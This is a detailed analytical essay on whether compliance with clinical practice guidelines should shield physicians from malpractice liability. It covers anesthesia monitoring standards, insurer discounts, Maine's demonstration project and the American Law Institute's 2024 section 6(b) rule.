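*Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) reviewed 266 closed insurance claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009 to judge how each would have ended under a hypothetical safe harbor, a law that protects physicians who followed designated guidelines. The outcome would have changed in the physician's favor in only 1 percent of the claims, or two or three claims. Because that number is so small, the true share could be as high as about 3 percent, but even then the law would save few physicians from paying.

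The Oregon result has at least three possible explanations. Many claims may concern mistakes that no guideline covers, many physicians may have departed from the guideline, and those who complied may have won already without a special law. The study's summary does not show how much each contributed. Like the older files, the Oregon claims leave out patients whom lawyers had already refused, and they cannot show whether a safe harbor would lead lawyers to refuse more. The 1 percent figure therefore measures only what a safe harbor would do for physicians already facing a claim.

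The Oregon researchers thought that a safe harbor might do more good by encouraging physicians to follow guidelines, which could prevent injuries. In terms of the firm-rule formula, they expected little from B, the saving in disputed cases, and more from G, the gain from safer care. They raised that gain only as a possibility, and they could not test it with closed claims, which all concerned care already given.

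Defense lawyers still find guidelines useful in the claims that go forward. Ellen Epstein Cohen, who defends physicians in Boston, told CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's medical community, that compliance can show that a physician's workup was reasonable even when the patient did badly. But she is describing only the cases that reach her office, so her account, like the insurers' files, leaves out disputes that never became claims.

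She also explained that a court judges physicians by the standard in force when they gave the treatment. Defense lawyers therefore look up the version of the guideline from that time, sometimes many years before the trial. A society that rewords its guideline after a bad verdict can help its members in disputes over later care, but claims over earlier treatment will still depend on the old text.

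## Strict standards and lawsuits in anesthesia and obstetrics

Anesthesiologists had some of the most expensive claims in medicine in the early 1980s, and they wrote stricter rules, though fear of lawsuits might have led them to write looser ones. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that they made up 3 percent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 percent of malpractice payouts, close to the national pattern. Many of the worst accidents happened because nobody noticed in time that the patient was getting no oxygen. Eichhorn chaired the Harvard committee that wrote the first standards and was then secretary of the national committee, so he knows the history well but is hardly neutral about the results.

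### What the monitoring standards required

The Harvard committee examined past claims because the hospitals' own malpractice insurer had raised questions, according to *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987). The departments adopted minimum standards in July 1985. The 1986 journal article of the same title describes them as "specific, detailed, mandatory" and affordable in any hospital. The committee had expected resistance from colleagues but met none.

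The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) used the Harvard text as a template and adopted national standards in October 1986. These required qualified anesthesia staff to stay in the room throughout every operation under anesthesia. Some practitioners still left patients alone on a ventilator while they took a break. Staff also had to measure the oxygen in the gas the patient breathed, display the heart's rhythm continuously, and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. Any ventilator needed a disconnection alarm. The standards defined "continuous" and "continual" and allowed for circumstances in which staff could not comply.

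The committee was more cautious about two newer devices. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through a sensor on the skin, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe. The 1986 text only "encouraged" both, because the committee did not want to require equipment that many hospitals could not yet get. The society made oximetry mandatory in 1989 and capnography later. Eichhorn says most American anesthesia professionals already did much of what the 1986 text required, and the resolution passed easily. The society therefore wrote firm rules mainly where compliance was already high, as the firm-rule formula predicts.

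Capnography became an issue in the suit against the Washington Hospital Center even though it was only "encouraged". Other texts were already stricter. *Standards of Care and Capnography*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), cites an August 1986 review article that examined 16 common ways of detecting a misplaced breathing tube and found all but one flawed or misleading. The review recommended measuring carbon dioxide routinely whenever possible.

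Both committees deliberately called their texts "standards of care" rather than "guidelines" or "recommendations". Eichhorn writes that a physician who injured a patient while willfully departing from them would be a "guaranteed automatic loser" in court, which he describes as an incentive to comply. He overstates the law, since a departure is usually only some evidence of negligence. But the committees apparently wanted physicians to fear departing from the standards. A society that expects its members to change their behavior may accept harsher consequences for those who break a rule because fewer members will then break it.

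### The Massachusetts discount

Insurers also offered a financial incentive. In 1987 the Massachusetts insurance commissioner approved an agreement on premium discounts between the state's society of anesthesiologists and the Joint Underwriting Association (JUA), a state-controlled malpractice insurer. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) puts the discount at 15 or 20 percent, depending on the type of policy. To qualify, anesthesiologists had to follow the ASA standards at all times and use oximetry and capnography where appropriate. *Plans Outlined to Help Departments Get Needed Safety Hardware* (Cass, 1987) ties the 20 percent discount to consistent use of both devices. The insurer was thus rewarding the use of equipment that the ASA still only encouraged.

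The JUA also moved anesthesiologists who followed its standards into lower risk classes, which saved them more than the discount did. By July 1990, this had cut the yearly premium for one type of policy from $24,268 to $17,219. The 20 percent discount lowered it further to about $13,775, or 43 percent less than the original price.

Turpin also gives the insurer's count of claims for injuries from lack of oxygen. The JUA averaged six to eight a year from 1975 until the program began in July 1987. It received six more in the second half of 1987, none of them against anesthesiologists in the program. It then received none for fifteen months and two between April 1989 and February 1990. Investigators traced one to faulty equipment. In the other, the patient had capnography but no oximetry, and the investigation was still open when Turpin wrote. In a shortened version of this history, claims fell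 from six a year to none in three years. The insurer's count supports the figure of six a year, but it shows only fifteen months without claims and ends less than three years after the program began.

### What else could explain the fall

If the JUA had kept receiving such claims at random at a rate of seven a year, the chance of receiving none in a given fifteen-month period would have been about 1 in 6,000. Something had changed, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the standards were the cause.

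The baseline may have been unusually high. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reports 27 major oxygen-deprivation claims at the JUA in the eighteen months before the end of 1986, or 18 a year. If that figure and Turpin's long-run average are both right, the insurer had received only five or six a year before then. The program would have started just after an unusually bad period, when claims were likely to fall somewhat anyway. Pierce and Turpin may also have counted different things.

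The drop to zero within six months was also oddly fast. Patients often make a claim a year or more after an injury, so some claims reported in 1988 should have concerned care given before July 1987. The program alone can hardly explain the drop unless the insurer heard of these injuries almost at once.

Gerald Zeitlin, a Massachusetts anesthesiologist whose colleagues were getting the discount, thought the evidence did not show cause and effect. In *Result of Standards Cited as Unclear So Far*, Zeitlin (1990) notes indirect evidence that deaths under anesthesia had already fallen sharply between 1955 and 1983. Nobody had studied the period from January 1984 to June 1987, so no valid comparison was possible. The insurer had told physicians that it knew of no claim from a later incident in which the standards "were applied and the monitors were used". That count excludes claims against anesthesiologists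 who joined the program but did not follow the standards in the case that went wrong. Those who joined early may also have been more careful than others or worked in better-equipped hospitals.

A Colorado insurer offers a rough comparison. It had safety guidelines for anesthesiologists but neither required them nor paid for compliance, and Turpin reports that claims fell there too. The insurer credited its guidelines. If it was right, guidelines can reduce claims without a discount, but claims may also have been falling for reasons unrelated to guidelines or discounts. Pierce believed that standards and monitors deserved much of the credit, but also listed better training, better practitioners, better-organized departments and more interest in risk management as possible causes.

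The Harvard hospitals kept better records of accidents, but they had few accidents. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, part of a government-sponsored review of safety practices, summarizes Eichhorn's study of over a million operations from 1976 to 1988. He found 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia and judged eight of them preventable. Only one of the 11 happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985. The standards covered about a quarter of the period, so even if the accident rate had not changed, one accident or none would fall in that quarter by chance at least one time in five. Eichhorn says a later review with more patients showed a more than fivefold reduction. He doubts anyone will ever run a randomized trial, because it would need enormous numbers of patients and leave some of them unmonitored.

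Eichhorn regards the insurance figures as the best proof that the standards worked. Harvard's anesthesia faculty paid 66 percent less for malpractice insurance in 1991 than in 1986, and he argues that actuaries lower prices only when they have a financial reason. But the Massachusetts discount came before there were results to reward. Zeitlin attributes it to the local anesthesiologists' leadership and to early research on closed claims, and calls it a carrot for "reluctant donkeys". Premiums were also falling for other specialties, and the JUA expected to cut its base rate for all physicians by 20 to 25 percent in 1991. The later cuts are better evidence because they followed a fall in losses, but new monitors or better training could also have contributed to that fall.

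### What closed claims add

Much of the argument for monitoring came from the ASA Closed Claims Study, which collects insurers' files on closed anesthesia claims. Its reviewers estimated early on that certain standards and monitors might have prevented 29 percent of the anesthetic deaths they examined. They were judging with hindsight and could not say how many patients had received similar care without harm. Still, the estimate shows why the committees began with monitoring.

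Claims data also suggest that the average anesthesia claim fell from about three times the cost of other claims to about the same cost. In the 1970s anesthesia accounted for about 3.5 percent of malpractice claims nationally and about 11 percent of their cost. Pierce found that at St. Paul, a large national insurer, anesthesia was still 3.5 percent of claims in the late 1980s but only 3.6 percent of the cost. Comparing one insurer with national figures is rough, but the drop is what one would expect if monitors were preventing brain damage and death while smaller injuries continued.

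The decline did not continue at that pace. The Doctors Company's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* reports that the frequency of claims against anesthesiologists the company insured stayed the same from 2005 to 2013 and fell by only one or two percent in 2014 and in 2015. An online law text from the LSU Law Center says that malpractice awards fell, but that there is no reliable statistical proof that deaths and injuries did.

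### Insurers' rules in obstetrics

Obstetric insurers also wrote firm rules. Mello says that the Utah Medical Insurance Association and a Colorado insurer made compliance a condition of malpractice coverage. She cites the Institute of Medicine's 1989 report on obstetric liability, but the report's insurance chapter, *Obstetrical Malpractice Insurance*, does not say that either company would refuse to cover a physician who broke its rules. It says that the Utah company's insured physicians were "expected to follow" a manual of protocols, which a panel of university faculty and insured physicians had drawn from the obstetricians' national guidelines and the company's claims. The Colorado company required physicians to record prenatal data on set forms and to use ultrasound on a fixed schedule near the end of pregnancy.

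Harvard's obstetric chiefs followed the anesthesiologists' example. They reviewed 54 claims from ten years, found about 30 areas in which uniform standards might prevent mishaps, and finished the first set in August 1987. They chose "standards" over "guidelines" and wanted measurable wording, so that hospitals could check compliance. The first set included standards for keeping fetal monitoring records and calling for help when the workload became unsafe. The chiefs left the harder questions for later, such as how to judge a baby's condition during labor and when to use forceps.

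In 1999 CRICO, Harvard's insurer, reported that obstetrics and gynecology had produced 14 percent of its claims since 1989 but more than 23 percent of its losses. Anesthesia produced 5 percent of claims and less than 6 percent of losses. Both specialties had firm standards by then. In the obstetric claims, the most common allegation was delay in treating fetal distress, and the most common problem reviewers identified was clinical judgment. A standard can require a monitor, but experts can still disagree about whether its tracing called for surgery. Obstetric losses consist largely of payments for newborns with brain damage, who may need care for life, so the comparison does not show that the obstetric standards failed.

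Other insurers feared the effect that Havighurst described. Some told the Institute of Medicine's researchers that they avoided clinical standards, partly because they thought physicians should run their own practices and partly because a patient's lawyer could use the insurer's advice against an insured physician who ignored it. The committee concluded that it had too little data to judge whether any of the insurers' programs worked.

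### The clinical pathway study

Ransom, Studdert and colleagues provided better evidence on obstetrics in a 2003 case-control study. They compared deliveries that had led to malpractice claims with deliveries that had not, and checked whether the staff had followed a clinical pathway, a plan that sets out the steps of care for a condition. The odds of a claim were nearly six times as high when staff had departed from the pathway, and the researchers attributed 36 percent of the claims to departures.

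Taking "nearly six" as 5.8, one can work out what share p of the claims involved a departure:

0.36 = p × (1 − 1/5.8), so p ≈ 0.43

An odds ratio of 5.8 then implies that staff departed from the pathway in about 12 percent of the controls. They followed it in 72 percent of all the deliveries studied, but claims made up a far larger share of those deliveries than they do in ordinary practice. The 88 percent implied for the controls is a better estimate of how often staff usually complied.

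Chance is unlikely to explain an odds ratio this large, but several other things could. The pathway may have prevented injuries. Staff who followed it may have been more careful overall or had easier deliveries. Lawyers may also have been more willing to sue when they found a departure. If they were six times as likely to accept a case with a departure, the odds ratio would be about six even if the pathway prevented no injuries. The researchers compared claims with deliveries in general, not with injured patients who never sued, so their design can't separate safer care from lawyers' screening. Either one gives a physician worried about being sued a reason to comply.

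Failure to monitor the fetus was the most common departure in both groups, accounting for 31 percent of departures among the claims and 32 percent among the controls. Because departures were more frequent among the claims, these shares and the estimates above imply that staff failed to monitor the fetus in about 13 percent of the claims and 4 percent of the controls.

The study also shows why a firm rule might suit obstetricians. If the rule's protection is worth as much as its added risk, it benefits them when more than half of claims involve no departure from the pathway, and about 57 percent of the claims in the study involved none. Lawyers would also have turned away some patients whose physicians had complied. But the 57 percent is only a rough guide, because some of those claims may have concerned matters the pathway did not cover.

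### When a firm rule was worth writing

Anesthesia was routine enough for fixed rules, and its precautions were cheap compared with the injuries they might prevent. Anesthesiologists also did not bear the full cost, because a hospital could buy the monitors that earned an anesthesiologist a discount. Cass, the JUA's risk manager, wrote his advice for anesthesiologists who needed to persuade their hospitals to do so.

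Protection in court helps only the few physicians who face a dispute, but the discount saved money each year for everyone who joined the Massachusetts program. The 20 percent discount was worth about $3,440 at the 1990 premium. If one participant in twenty had a disputed case in a given year, the discounts would total almost $69,000 per dispute, before counting any injuries prevented. Similar offers soon followed elsewhere. Kansas anesthesiologists negotiated a 25 percent reduction with a physician-owned insurer, and the discount in Texas rose from 6 percent to 25 percent. Louisiana's medical insurer went further and made oximeters compulsory.

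Such offers were harder to arrange in other fields. Several specialties applied to the Massachusetts insurer for lower rates, but it accepted only anesthesiology as a suitable test. Some companies told the Institute of Medicine's researchers that state commissioners had rejected their discount plans, and others feared that customers would object. CRICO eventually extended the idea. It charges anesthesiologists 35 percent less if they take part in simulation training and some shorter activities, and it adopted similar incentives for obstetricians, according to a letter about its safety programs, PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*. These incentives reward training more than following a written rule.

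Eichhorn thinks it "highly unlikely" that the ASA will write any new detailed standards of care like those of 1986, partly because the legal consequences are so large. The society's standards committee now has "practice parameters" in its name, the same flexible term that the AMA chose, and develops these parameters through long reviews of the evidence. Eichhorn adds that plaintiffs' lawyers arguably treat the parameters as standards of care anyway.

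## State laws that made guideline compliance a defense

A physician who followed a guideline usually still has to persuade the jury that the guideline described proper care. In the 1990s, several American states passed laws that gave compliance more weight. Maine's law went further in practice than the others.

### Maine's demonstration project

The General Accounting Office's *Medical Malpractice* (1993) traces Maine's experiment with guidelines to an informal meeting between the state's medical association and the state employees' union, which wanted to lower the cost of health care and get more physicians to deliver babies in rural areas. Supporters believed that physicians ordered unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, a habit known as defensive medicine, and would not stop unless the law protected them. The legislature declined to cap damages for pain and suffering, but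 in April 1990 it approved the experiment for five years.

A committee for each specialty chose the guidelines. Physicians held two thirds of the seats, and most of the other members represented patients or those who pay for care. The committees used insurers' claims data to find the procedures that led to lawsuits. The state's licensing boards then held public hearings and adopted the guidelines as rules with the force of law. The project began with anesthesiology, emergency medicine, and obstetrics and gynecology. Radiologists asked to join in 1991, while cardiologists decided against it. GAO gives the number of guidelines as 20 but lists only 19. *Maine's Medical Liability Demonstration Project* (Smith 2011) also gives the number as 19. Smith was the medical association's lawyer.

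Physicians chose whether to enroll, and the defense would be available only if at least half of each specialty did. All four specialties easily passed that mark, with enrollment ranging from 86% of radiologists (59 of 69) to 92% of emergency physicians (111 of 121). A leading malpractice insurer had warned against enrolling because it worried that patients might eventually win the right to use the guidelines too. One of its defense lawyers predicted "check-list litigation", in which missing an item would suggest negligence. Some physicians stayed out on the insurer's advice. The insurer still supplied the committees with claims data.

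The law covered claims that arose from 1992 through 1996. An enrolled physician sued by a patient could plead compliance with a guideline as an affirmative defense. The physician had to prove compliance, a condition that already appears in an amendment to the original bill, the Maine Legislature's *House Amendment to S.P. 782, L.D. 2023*. Suppose a patient suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen and claimed that the anesthesiologist had not monitored the oxygen level properly. Normally each side's experts would argue about how and how often to check it. Under Maine's law, the anesthesia guideline settled that question without expert testimony. The patient could still argue that the guideline did not fit the case or that the anesthesiologist had not followed it, and a jury could decide both points.

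Patients could not cite the guidelines against physicians. Mello describes this ban as complete and says it also protected physicians who had not enrolled. But GAO reports that a patient could use a guideline once the physician had put it in evidence.

The ban probably did not reduce C, the added loss in the firm-rule formula, to zero. Bovbjerg and Berenson (2012) note in *The Value of Clinical Practice Guidelines as Malpractice "Safe Harbors"* that a lawyer can use a barred guideline to find an expert who agrees with it, and the expert can then explain the research behind it to the jury without mentioning the guideline. Maine's committees had copied most of their texts from national societies, so such experts must have been easy to find.

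### Other states and Congress

Florida's 1992 law resembled Maine's but had no such ban. Mello explains that patients could offer a guideline as evidence of the standard of care, although departing from it did not by itself establish negligence. The law raised B, the saving when a physician complied, and left C roughly the same as under ordinary law.

Florida's agency planned to adopt 50 guidelines by the end of 1993, but the state's demonstration project, which began in 1996, covered only caesarean deliveries. Only about 20 percent of eligible physicians joined, and the project ended in 1998. These figures come from a 2007 article quoted in *Clinical Practice Guidelines as Legal Standards* (2009), a fact sheet by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes safe harbors.

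In Maine, by contrast, more than 85 percent of physicians in every specialty enrolled. Physicians' fear that patients would use the guidelines against them could explain the difference, but Maine was also small enough for its emergency medicine committee to consult every emergency physician in the state. When researchers asked Maine physicians why they had joined, only 13 percent mentioned a lower risk of lawsuits and 6 percent mentioned protection from lawyers. The most common specific answer, at 15 percent, was that the guidelines were reasonable or required no change in practice.

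Kentucky gave compliance less force than Maine did. A physician who followed a guideline was only presumed to have met the standard of care, and the patient could rebut that presumption. Bovbjerg and Berenson doubt that the same presumption would change much in the Healthy Americans Act, a 2009 bill by Senator Ron Wyden that proposed it nationally, and their criticism applies equally to Kentucky. A patient needs an expert to bring a malpractice case, and the jury may believe that expert over the presumption. The physician therefore still has to hire experts to defend the treatment and explain why the guideline applies.

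Lawmakers also tried stronger protection, but in Minnesota and under federal law it had no effect because nobody supplied the guidelines. Minnesota's 1992 law let the state's health commissioner approve guidelines as an absolute defense, but the commissioner had approved none by June 1993, and the project later expired. A 1972 federal law had already created bodies to set standards for the care that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays for, and it protected physicians who followed those standards from later suits for not doing more. Critics called the planned guidelines "cookbook medicine", and the bodies never issued them.

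In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a pilot program in which physicians would not be liable for malpractice if they complied with guidelines from the federal agency that Congress had created in 1989. According to Bovbjerg and Berenson, the agency later almost lost its funding because some of its guidelines threatened the habits of politically powerful specialists, and it stopped issuing guidelines. The idea of a safe harbor returned under President Obama, when two deficit commissions endorsed it in 2010 and his administration paid for a project in Oregon. Bovbjerg and Berenson wrote in 2012 that no state had a working safe harbor.

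### What changed in Maine

By September 1993, no one had identified a lawsuit affected by Maine's guidelines. Mello reports that studies published up to December 1997 found only one case in which physicians had used the defense. Smith estimated in 1993 that the guidelines covered only 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state, so the defense's rare use doesn't necessarily mean the project failed.

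A rough calculation shows that the defense would apply to few claims. GAO cites a large national insurer that received 13.9 claims per 100 physicians in 1991, and Smith says that more than 400 Maine physicians enrolled. At the insurer's rate, 400 physicians would face about 56 claims a year, or 278 in five years. If the guidelines covered 3 to 4 percent of those claims, they would apply to 8 to 11. If the physicians had complied in half of those, the defense would apply to 4 to 6.

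The true number could be higher, because the four specialties attract more claims than average and the committees chose many procedures for their claims history. Some claims from 1995 and 1996 were also probably still open at the end of 1997. Others may have ended at the screening panel that heard Maine's malpractice claims before trial. If the panel ruled unanimously against the patient, the jury could hear about it. Lawyers told GAO that the guidelines were most likely to matter at this stage, because a patient who lost before the panel might give up. There would then be no court case in which the physician had used the defense.

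The simulation with Oregon claims suggests a similarly small effect of 1 percent, which would be about three of Maine's hypothetical 278 claims. The two estimates are based on different guidelines and groups of physicians, so they agree only approximately.

Maine's Bureau of Insurance concluded that the project had no measurable effect on claims, the cost of settling them or malpractice premiums, according to an article that the Center for Justice & Democracy quotes. An effect would have been very hard to detect. Even if the guidelines had prevented every claim they covered, there would have been only about two fewer claims a year out of 56, and chance alone would commonly move the yearly total up or down by seven or eight.

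GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) reports that federal auditors also lacked the data to tell whether the guidelines had reduced defensive medicine. The state's major insurer would have had to combine records from six incompatible claim systems, and some older claims had become inaccessible. Physicians also recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently, and too many other factors affected how many tests they ordered to isolate the guidelines' effect.

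The best evidence on medical care comes from obstetrics. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a federally funded evaluation of five of Maine's obstetric guidelines. The researchers planned to compare Maine with New Hampshire and Vermont before and after the law, using hospital discharge records from 1987 to 1995 and a sample of 1,800 medical records, and to survey obstetricians. This design is much stronger than the before-and-after counts from anesthesia, because a trend that affected all of New England would show up in the other two states too.

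A study that Deprez published in 1996, probably from this project, found almost no effect. According to Mello's summary of its preliminary results, rates of failure to progress in labor, fetal distress and prolonged pregnancy did not improve appreciably, and the project did not significantly reduce caesarean sections. Only a small percentage of the physicians surveyed thought the guidelines had affected caesarean rates, defensive medicine or their risk of a malpractice suit.

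One reason may be that most of the obstetric guidelines were national standards that many Maine physicians already followed, so the law could not change those physicians' behavior. The committees also had no role in teaching the guidelines or checking whether physicians used them.

GAO's auditors heard a more favorable account when they telephoned eight enrolled physicians, two from each specialty, whose names came from a licensing board. The physicians generally said they felt less need to practice defensively. One anesthesiologist had become confident enough to tell surgeons that certain preoperative tests were unnecessary. Interviews with eight physicians are weak evidence, but they do not contradict the obstetric study, which did not examine preoperative tests. The law could have changed testing in anesthesia without affecting deliveries.

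Maine lawmakers repealed the statute through chapter 668 of the public laws of 1999, according to the Legislature's official record of its history, *Medical liability demonstration project*.

### What the committees wrote

Physicians writing a safe harbor for their colleagues have a motive to set lenient standards. A guideline that is easier to follow protects more physicians, and under Maine's ban patients could not use it against them. The Center for Justice & Democracy warned in 2009 that medical societies would become more biased if they knew their guidelines would clear their own members.

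Maine's guidelines show little sign of leniency. The obstetric committee mostly adopted the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' guidelines word for word, and updated them in 1993 when the college revised its own. The anesthesia committee used the American Society of Anesthesiologists' standards for everything except preoperative tests. Its members thought that a national standard would have more credibility in court and that Maine's anesthesiologists would find it hard to reject. A safe harbor depends on a court accepting the guideline, so drafters have some reason not to make the guideline too lenient.

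In a few places the committees were stricter than the national societies. The radiologists extended a rule from the national mammogram guideline to their other guidelines, requiring radiologists to make sure, and document, that the referring physician had received any worrying results. If a patient had come without a referral, the radiologist had to send such results by certified mail and follow up. One enrolled physician told GAO that the guidelines had led his hospital to buy equipment it needed to comply.

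The committees deliberately wrote some guidelines that required less care than physicians customarily gave. Emergency physicians had been X-raying the necks of most patients with acute injuries, but the new guideline let them skip the X-ray if the patient had no neck pain or tenderness, showed no sign of nerve damage, and could give a reliable history and be examined reliably. The committee estimated that each X-ray avoided would save about $115. The anesthesia committee similarly listed the tests required before an operation, by age and sex. A healthy man between 40 and 50 needed a recent electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), but a healthy woman of the same age did not.

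A safe harbor matters most for guidelines that call for fewer tests than physicians customarily order. GAO describes a study of 1,500 skull X-rays, which found that X-raying only patients with certain symptoms would have avoided 435 of them but missed one fracture. Custom would have counted against the physician who missed it, but a defense like Maine's would have protected that physician. Custom also makes it impossible to judge the neck X-ray guideline from malpractice claims. A chairman of the emergency committee pointed out that nobody in Maine had ever sued over a missing neck X-ray, because physicians ordered one almost automatically.

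Mostly, though, the committees narrowed the guidelines by choosing subjects that suited a short text. Most guidelines were a few pages long. The chairs explained that physicians would have trouble telling when a complicated guideline applied and proving that they had followed it. The emergency committee dropped a plan for guidelines on missed diagnoses because they would have been too complex. The committees also avoided anything that required expensive equipment found only at the largest hospitals, since physicians in small hospitals could not have complied. This choice kept out some of the most advanced care and many of the decisions that experts dispute in court, which helps explain why the guidelines covered so little of medical practice.

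The committees relied heavily on texts that national societies had written for other purposes, so Maine did not really test how physicians write guidelines when they expect immunity. A society might write a more lenient guideline if it knew while writing that the guideline would protect its own members. An AI developer would be in that position under a safe harbor based on its own safety framework. Maine also put members of the public on each committee and required public hearings, but because every committee had these precautions, the state could not tell how much they mattered.

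Bovbjerg and Berenson are more critical of the drafting, calling Maine's guidelines often vague and full of exceptions, though they add that this was normal for guidelines at the time. Physicians could depart from the anesthesia rules in extenuating circumstances if they recorded the reasons. The national society's own monitoring standards already allowed exceptions, so the safe harbor probably did not create the ones for monitoring. Under the barium enema guideline (for X-rays of the large intestine), physicians were to modify any part of the examination as circumstances required. A physician who changed the procedure could therefore still claim to have complied, but a patient's expert could just as easily argue that the circumstances had called for something else.

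OMIC, which insures ophthalmologists and so has an interest in flexible rules, defended such exceptions. It advised that guidelines written to control liability should generally allow deviations so that physicians could still act in a patient's best interests. It also reported that in more than 400 claims over six years, no plaintiff had managed to introduce an ophthalmology guideline of this kind at trial. Most claims never reach trial, so this is weak evidence of how judges would have ruled, but it suggests that the risk the exceptions guarded against was small for ophthalmologists in those years.

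Better research would not completely remove the difficulty. Bovbjerg and Berenson give the example of a screening test that clearly benefits women above one age and clearly does not benefit those below another. Between the two ages, the evidence may be weak or conflicting. A guideline can give firm instructions for the older and younger women, but for those in between it must either leave the choice to the physician, which gives the physician little protection, or draw a line the evidence does not support.

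## Should a guideline protect physicians more than it condemns them?

Maine's law let physicians defend themselves with a guideline but let patients cite it only if the physician had done so first. In May 2024 the members of the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved a milder one-way rule in their Restatement of malpractice law. Under that rule, a guideline would help a physician who followed it more than it would help a patient whose physician did not.

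Hall, who argued in 1991 that compliance should be a sufficient defense, is one of the three reporters who drafted the Restatement. *A Bridge Too Far* (2025), by Stewart and Peck, two plaintiffs' lawyers who advised on the project, urges courts to reject the rule. Hall's reply, *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026), argues that they attacked a much stronger rule than the one the ALI approved.

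### What section 6(b) would change

Section 5 of the Restatement requires the care that similar medical providers regard as competent. Peters (2024), a law professor who took part in the project, explains that under this definition customary practice is still relevant but does not bind the jury. He considers the change less radical than it looks, because many states have already abandoned the custom test and others ignore it in practice.

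Under Section 6(b), evidence that a physician complied with a "relevant and authoritative" guideline may rebut the patient's claim. It may also be "sufficient to find that the provider met an acceptable alternative standard of care", which means that a jury may decide for the physician on that evidence alone but doesn't have to. The judge decides whether the guideline is authoritative.

Hall illustrates the rule with mammograms. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel the federal health department created, advises women without elevated risk that they need a mammogram only every two years. Suppose a physician discusses the pros and cons with a low-risk patient and tells her she does not need one every year. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns she has stage 3 breast cancer. She sues, and her expert testifies that yearly tests are better and would have caught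 the cancer earlier. Under section 6(b), the Task Force's recommendation is enough to get the physician's defense to a jury, even if he has no expert of his own on the standard of care.

Now suppose the patient has no such expert but shows that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly mammograms. She would lose before the case reached a jury, because a departure from one guideline is not enough to prove a breach.

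| Patient's evidence on the standard of care | Physician's evidence | Result under section 6(b) |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | Compliance with an authoritative guideline, no expert | The jury decides |
| Departure from a guideline, no expert | None needed | The patient loses without a trial |
| An expert, who may also cite a guideline | An expert, who may also cite a guideline | The jury decides |

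The two sides are treated differently only when one of them has no expert. That should be uncommon, and the reporters expect that someone will usually still have to testify about whether the guideline is authoritative, how it applies to the patient, or whether the physician followed it. In the survey of malpractice lawyers by Hyams's group, which Mello cites, only 4.7 percent thought that using a guideline reduced the need for an expert, while about 12 percent thought it increased the need. Section 6(b) would therefore probably change few trials.

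### Case law and hearsay

Stewart and Peck object that no court has given a guideline a different role depending on which side offered it. The reporters partly concede this, calling their own rule "asymmetric" and its support in the case law "limited".

Hall's best case is *Arpin v. United States* (2008), in which Judge Richard Posner applied Illinois law. The trial judge had accepted an expert's opinion that a physician who supervises a trainee must always also examine the patient. The appeals court rejected that opinion because Medicare's payment rules did not require it and the plaintiff had not shown that the standard of care was higher. Stewart and Peck dismiss this as a passing comment, since the court upheld the finding of negligence on another ground. Hall answers that the court still rejected the first theory of negligence as a matter of law. His reading seems right, but *Arpin*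 concerned a federal payment rule rather than a guideline that physicians wrote for themselves.

The cases on the other side are also weaker than Stewart and Peck suggest. In *Jewett*, the Ohio Caesarean case, compliance was not a sufficient defense, and section 6(b) would produce the same result. In *Yi* (2024), a New York licensing case, the court declined to treat cancer and radiology guidelines as the standard of care against a physician, which fits the Restatement's view that a departure alone proves little. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a federal appeals court rejected guidelines as a defense because pathology societies had written them to protect their own members. None of these courts adopted or rejected a rule like section 6(b).

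Stewart and Peck also object that jurors would be treating hearsay as proof. Hall replies that section 6(b) does not change the rules of evidence. The physician would still need a hearsay exception, and the patient's experts could still attack the guideline.

He is right about the text, but the hearsay rules could make section 6(b) hard to use. Under the learned-treatise exception, a physician without an expert would have to introduce the guideline while cross-examining the patient's expert. If that expert refused to accept the guideline as reliable, the physician would need the judge to recognize it as reliable. Lawyers could coach their experts to refuse, as they did before 1975.

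Each state's courts will decide whether to follow the Restatement. As of August 2026, the American Law Institute's *Torts* project page still described the official text as in preparation. Hall's reply, posted online in February 2026, cites no decision that adopts or rejects section 6(b). According to a summary of an article on the new standard of care, posted by the American Law Institute, states may adopt the recommendations at different times and to different degrees, and many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

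Courts have refused to follow the ALI before. Stewart writes that in the decade after its Restatement on product liability, courts roundly rejected the core of its rules on defective design. In May 2025 a leader of the plaintiffs' lawyers' national association called for "forceful resistance" to the guideline rule. But Hall reports that the ALI's own members approved the project without significant dissent and that none of them moved to amend or delete section 6(b).

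### One acceptable way among several

Hall still reasons, as he did in 1991, that following one of several acceptable approaches is stronger evidence of proper care than departing from it is of negligence. He now ties this to the burden of proof, since a patient must show that the physician's care met no acceptable standard.

Hall compares guidelines with the instructions that federal regulators approve for a drug. Courts in several states have treated following the instructions as enough evidence of proper use to support a finding for the physician. A departure does not by itself establish negligence, because physicians often have good reasons to prescribe a drug in other ways. A California court added that drug makers' recommendations are always conservative. The comparison therefore helps Hall where a guideline is also cautious, since a physician who meets a demanding standard has very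 likely met the ordinary one. It doesn't help him with mammograms, where the Task Force recommends less testing than other bodies do. Following that advice shows competent care only if less testing is in fact acceptable.

How much a departure from a guideline proves also depends on how many physicians follow it. Mello cites a review by Grilli and Lomas of 23 studies published between 1980 and 1991. Across 143 sets of guidelines, average compliance was only 54.5 percent. Compliance was highest in cardiology and oncology, at a little over 60 percent, and lower for complex procedures. One study described a chest-pain guideline as "successfully implemented" when 64 percent of physicians complied. At one university clinic, only 13 percent of patients received the yearly mammogram that guidelines then prescribed.

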